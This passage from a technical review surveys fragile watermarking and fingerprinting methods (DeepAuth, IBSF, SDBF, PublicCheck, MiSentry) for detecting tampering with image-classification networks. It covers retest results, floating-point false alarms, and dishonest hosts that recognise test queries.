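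Compression is harder to detect than retraining on false labels because its rounding errors are small and partly cancel, while retraining pushes many weights in a common direction. More careful compression than was used in this test might be even harder to detect.

### Later designs

Later researchers have either trained the model to react to secret images or looked for better places to put the test images.

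#### Trigger images and key samples

In *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2021) generate a set of images from a secret key and train the model to classify them along with its normal training images. Malicious fine-tuning then makes the model's classifications of the secret images unstable. They report that the method detected such tuning on three data sets. Unlike sensitive samples, it requires the owner to change the model before release.

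In *DeepAuth*, Lao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also retrain the model, but they give each customer's copy its own signature. They distort images until the network misclassifies them, keep those whose internal features in the network least resemble those of normal images, and bring the two competing logits within 0.0005 of each other. They then retrain the model just enough to change its answers to ten of these key samples. To keep the decision boundary from moving too far, they also train on the images from one step before and one step after each key sample, labelled with the model's original answers.

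The team made 1,024 marked copies of a model in this way. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fell by 0.92 to 1.57 points on ImageNet. After 1,000 BadNets attacks, 2.0% of the altered MNIST networks still gave all ten correct answers, while none of the CIFAR-10 networks did. No network passed the exact check after its output layer was fine-tuned.

#### Samples near decision boundaries

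Other designs search directly for near-ties between classes, without changing the model. In *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) adjust an image until the model gives all classes similar probabilities. When they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network at a learning rate of 0.00001, its answers changed for 75% of these images and 1.21% of ordinary ones. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to all the weights changed the answers for 70% of the adjusted images and 0.05% of the ordinary ones.

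*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* puts one image on each side of a decision boundary, so that a shift in either direction should change how one of them is classified. The checker needs the model's class scores, not just its top label, because it first passes them through a small secret layer that reduces them to two classes. The table compares these pairs with random pairs from AID, an earlier design whose samples are meant to activate many neurons.

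| Data set | Backdoor: new pairs | Backdoor: AID pairs | 8-bit storage: new pairs | 8-bit storage: AID pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.59% | 85.40% | 44.67% | 64.00% |
| German traffic signs | 92.61% | 74.93% | 79.33% | 83.33% |
| Flowers | 99.20% | 48.47% | 49.33% | 50.67% |

The new pairs detected backdoors much more often but were worse at detecting 8-bit storage on all three data sets. They probably did worse there, as the paper also suggests, because two almost identical images test the same small stretch of boundary, whereas two unrelated images give the checker two separate chances to detect a change.

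A boundary between more classes gives better odds. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, look for places where $K$ classes are nearly tied by maximizing

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

over the $K$ leading classes. If a change is equally likely to favour any of them, the original winner stays ahead about one time in $K$, so the label changes 50% of the time with two classes and 90% with ten. Real alterations are less even-handed. For attacks on a single chosen image in CIFAR-10, which alter the model very little, one sample's detection rate rose from 35.7% with two classes to 65.2% with ten. Five samples detected every kind of tampering in the study, provided that enough classes met at the boundary.

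For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the method, IBSF, took 3.91 seconds per sample, compared with 141.36 seconds for the sensitive samples of He and colleagues. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea by looking for steep boundaries, where the outputs change especially quickly, and spreading the samples over more of the boundary.

#### Making samples without the weights

Most of these methods need gradients and therefore full access to the model. *Michscan* (2025) notes that a customer who licenses a model may have only black-box access, and so depends on the owner for the test images. It instead checks a running model by measuring its power use, which is feasible for a device the customer has but hardly for a remote cloud server.

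PublicCheck (2023), which IBSF's developers used for comparison, needs no gradients from the classifier. It alters images with a separate generative model until the classifier's label changes. Yin and colleagues present their method as needing only the output probabilities, but their formula uses the gradient of those probabilities with respect to the image. Someone without the weights would have to estimate that gradient through many queries.

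Bai and colleagues see little practical value in making IBSF samples without access to the model's weights, because the owner has the weights and can give the samples to a trusted third party. They also warn that if someone generates samples by querying a model that an attacker has already altered, the altered answers become the reference.

### A retest of five designs

Hoque and colleagues tested five designs on the same models, covering three architectures and three data sets. One design, MiSentry, makes samples by comparing the original model with a collection of altered versions. The table shows the share of test images whose label changed after each kind of alteration.

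| Change to the model | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | MiSentry | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer fine-tuned | 0.24% | 0.01% | 2.46% | 0.50% | 15.47% | 21.36% |
| Error on one chosen image | 0.86% | 18.88% | 5.61% | 4.48% | 13.19% | 18.95% |
| BadNets backdoor | 6.44% | 30.61% | 49.76% | 38.71% | 76.25% | 79.42% |
| Up to five bit flips | 2.33% | 0.03% | 25.74% | 10.02% | 47.24% | 48.01% |
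| Storage in 4 to 8 bits | 21.09% | 18.76% | 51.72% | 43.02% | 61.04% | 66.39% |
| Pruning of 5% to 40% | 11.61% | 9.68% | 40.84% | 28.06% | 61.39% | 62.04% |

SDBF did best in every row. If each of its samples had the average chance of changing, about 13 would give a 95% chance of detecting output-layer fine-tuning. Sensitive samples beat ordinary images on only two of the six changes, a much weaker result than in He and colleagues' own tests.

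The version of the method used in the retest may explain part of the difference. Hoque and colleagues adapted the released code, and describe its objective as the sensitivity of a combined log-probability over several classes. In the one-layer example, the sum of the two log-probabilities changes with the gap between the logits at a rate of $1-2p$. This rate is zero at a tie and largest in magnitude when the classifier is confident, so maximizing its magnitude could push images away from the boundary, whereas the formula with plain probabilities pushes them toward it. The retest also measured samples one at a time, so it did not benefit from choosing a set that covers many neurons.

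### False alarms from ordinary arithmetic

He et al. state that their method produces no false alarms because a neural network always gives the same output for the same input. This assumes that every machine does the arithmetic identically. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of a sum can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding.

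Different processors and software libraries add the terms of a layer in different orders, which can slightly change its output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore treats a deployed network as a different mathematical object from the theoretical model with the same weights. The differences in output are usually far too small to change the label of an ordinary photograph, but test images near a decision boundary are designed to be sensitive to small differences.

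*DeepAuth*'s key samples start with a gap of less than 0.0005 between two logits. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so two logits of that size could easily become equal or change places. A host that runs the correct 32-bit weights in 16-bit arithmetic to save time could therefore fail the check. That failure is a false alarm only if the customer approved 16-bit arithmetic. Changing how the service resizes or compresses incoming images could also cause the check to fail.

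Tolerating some wrong answers reduces false alarms but lets more altered models through. In Lao and colleagues' backdoor test on MNIST, the share of altered networks that passed rose from 2.0% with no tolerance to 5.5% at a tolerance of 10% and 13.7% at 20%. An owner could instead run the samples on several kinds of hardware in advance and discard any whose label varies, but this would probably remove some of the most sensitive samples.

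### Hosts that recognize the test

A dishonest host can also keep the original model and use it to answer any query that looks like a test. He et al. expected natural-looking samples to prevent this, but Hoque et al. show that looking natural to a person isn't enough.

Part of the problem is unavoidable. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the share of test images and the share of ordinary images whose labels change when someone alters the model. Hoque and colleagues prove that the best possible detector of test images has a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on test images and on ordinary ones, of at least

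$$\frac{1+|\Delta|}{2}$$

For SDBF, the average difference was 42.3 percentage points, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 71.1%. In practice, detectors built for a known design recognized between 96.1% and 100% of the test images.

If the host answered those queries from the original model, all five designs became less efficient than ordinary images. A customer needed at least 2,589 queries with any of the designs to have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers, but only 221 with ordinary images. The result depends on what the host knows. Detectors not trained on PublicCheck's images recognized only 54.4% of them, and against the least suitable detector, PublicCheck needed 66 queries.

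IBSF was tested against a simulated hostile provider that had 1,000 of its samples and could alter the model while preserving the model's answers to them. Those samples no longer detected any changes, but the detection rate of fresh samples fell by only about 10%. Fresh samples are therefore a good defense when old ones leak, but they don't address a provider that recognizes new samples by their general characteristics.

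MiSentry is designed to hide its samples by keeping the uncertainty of the model's outputs within a normal range, but the host still recognized 96.1% of them. Hoque and colleagues designed a stricter method, MAZE, which reduced recognition to 60.5%. However, the labels of the images MAZE successfully modified changed in only 7.19% of cases, compared with 7.10% for ordinary images, so the modified images had almost no advantage over ordinary ones.

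They limit their conclusions to the designs, models and alterations they tested, and some of the problem may be fixable. The sensitive samples had the smallest advantage over ordinary images, 5.9 percentage points, yet the host recognized 99.8% of them. Traces of how the software made the images must have revealed them, and a better method might leave fewer. But the detectors did not use query timing or account history, which a real host could.

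A customer who distrusts the host can instead send many ordinary images in the same way as normal traffic. This costs more and works badly for small changes, as the 0.24% for output-layer fine-tuning shows. To guard against dishonest execution, He and colleagues recommend protected processor areas, such as Intel's SGX, which can prove to a customer what code is running. If a host offers such an area, the code inside it could also hash the weights it loads, and the customer would have much less need for test images.
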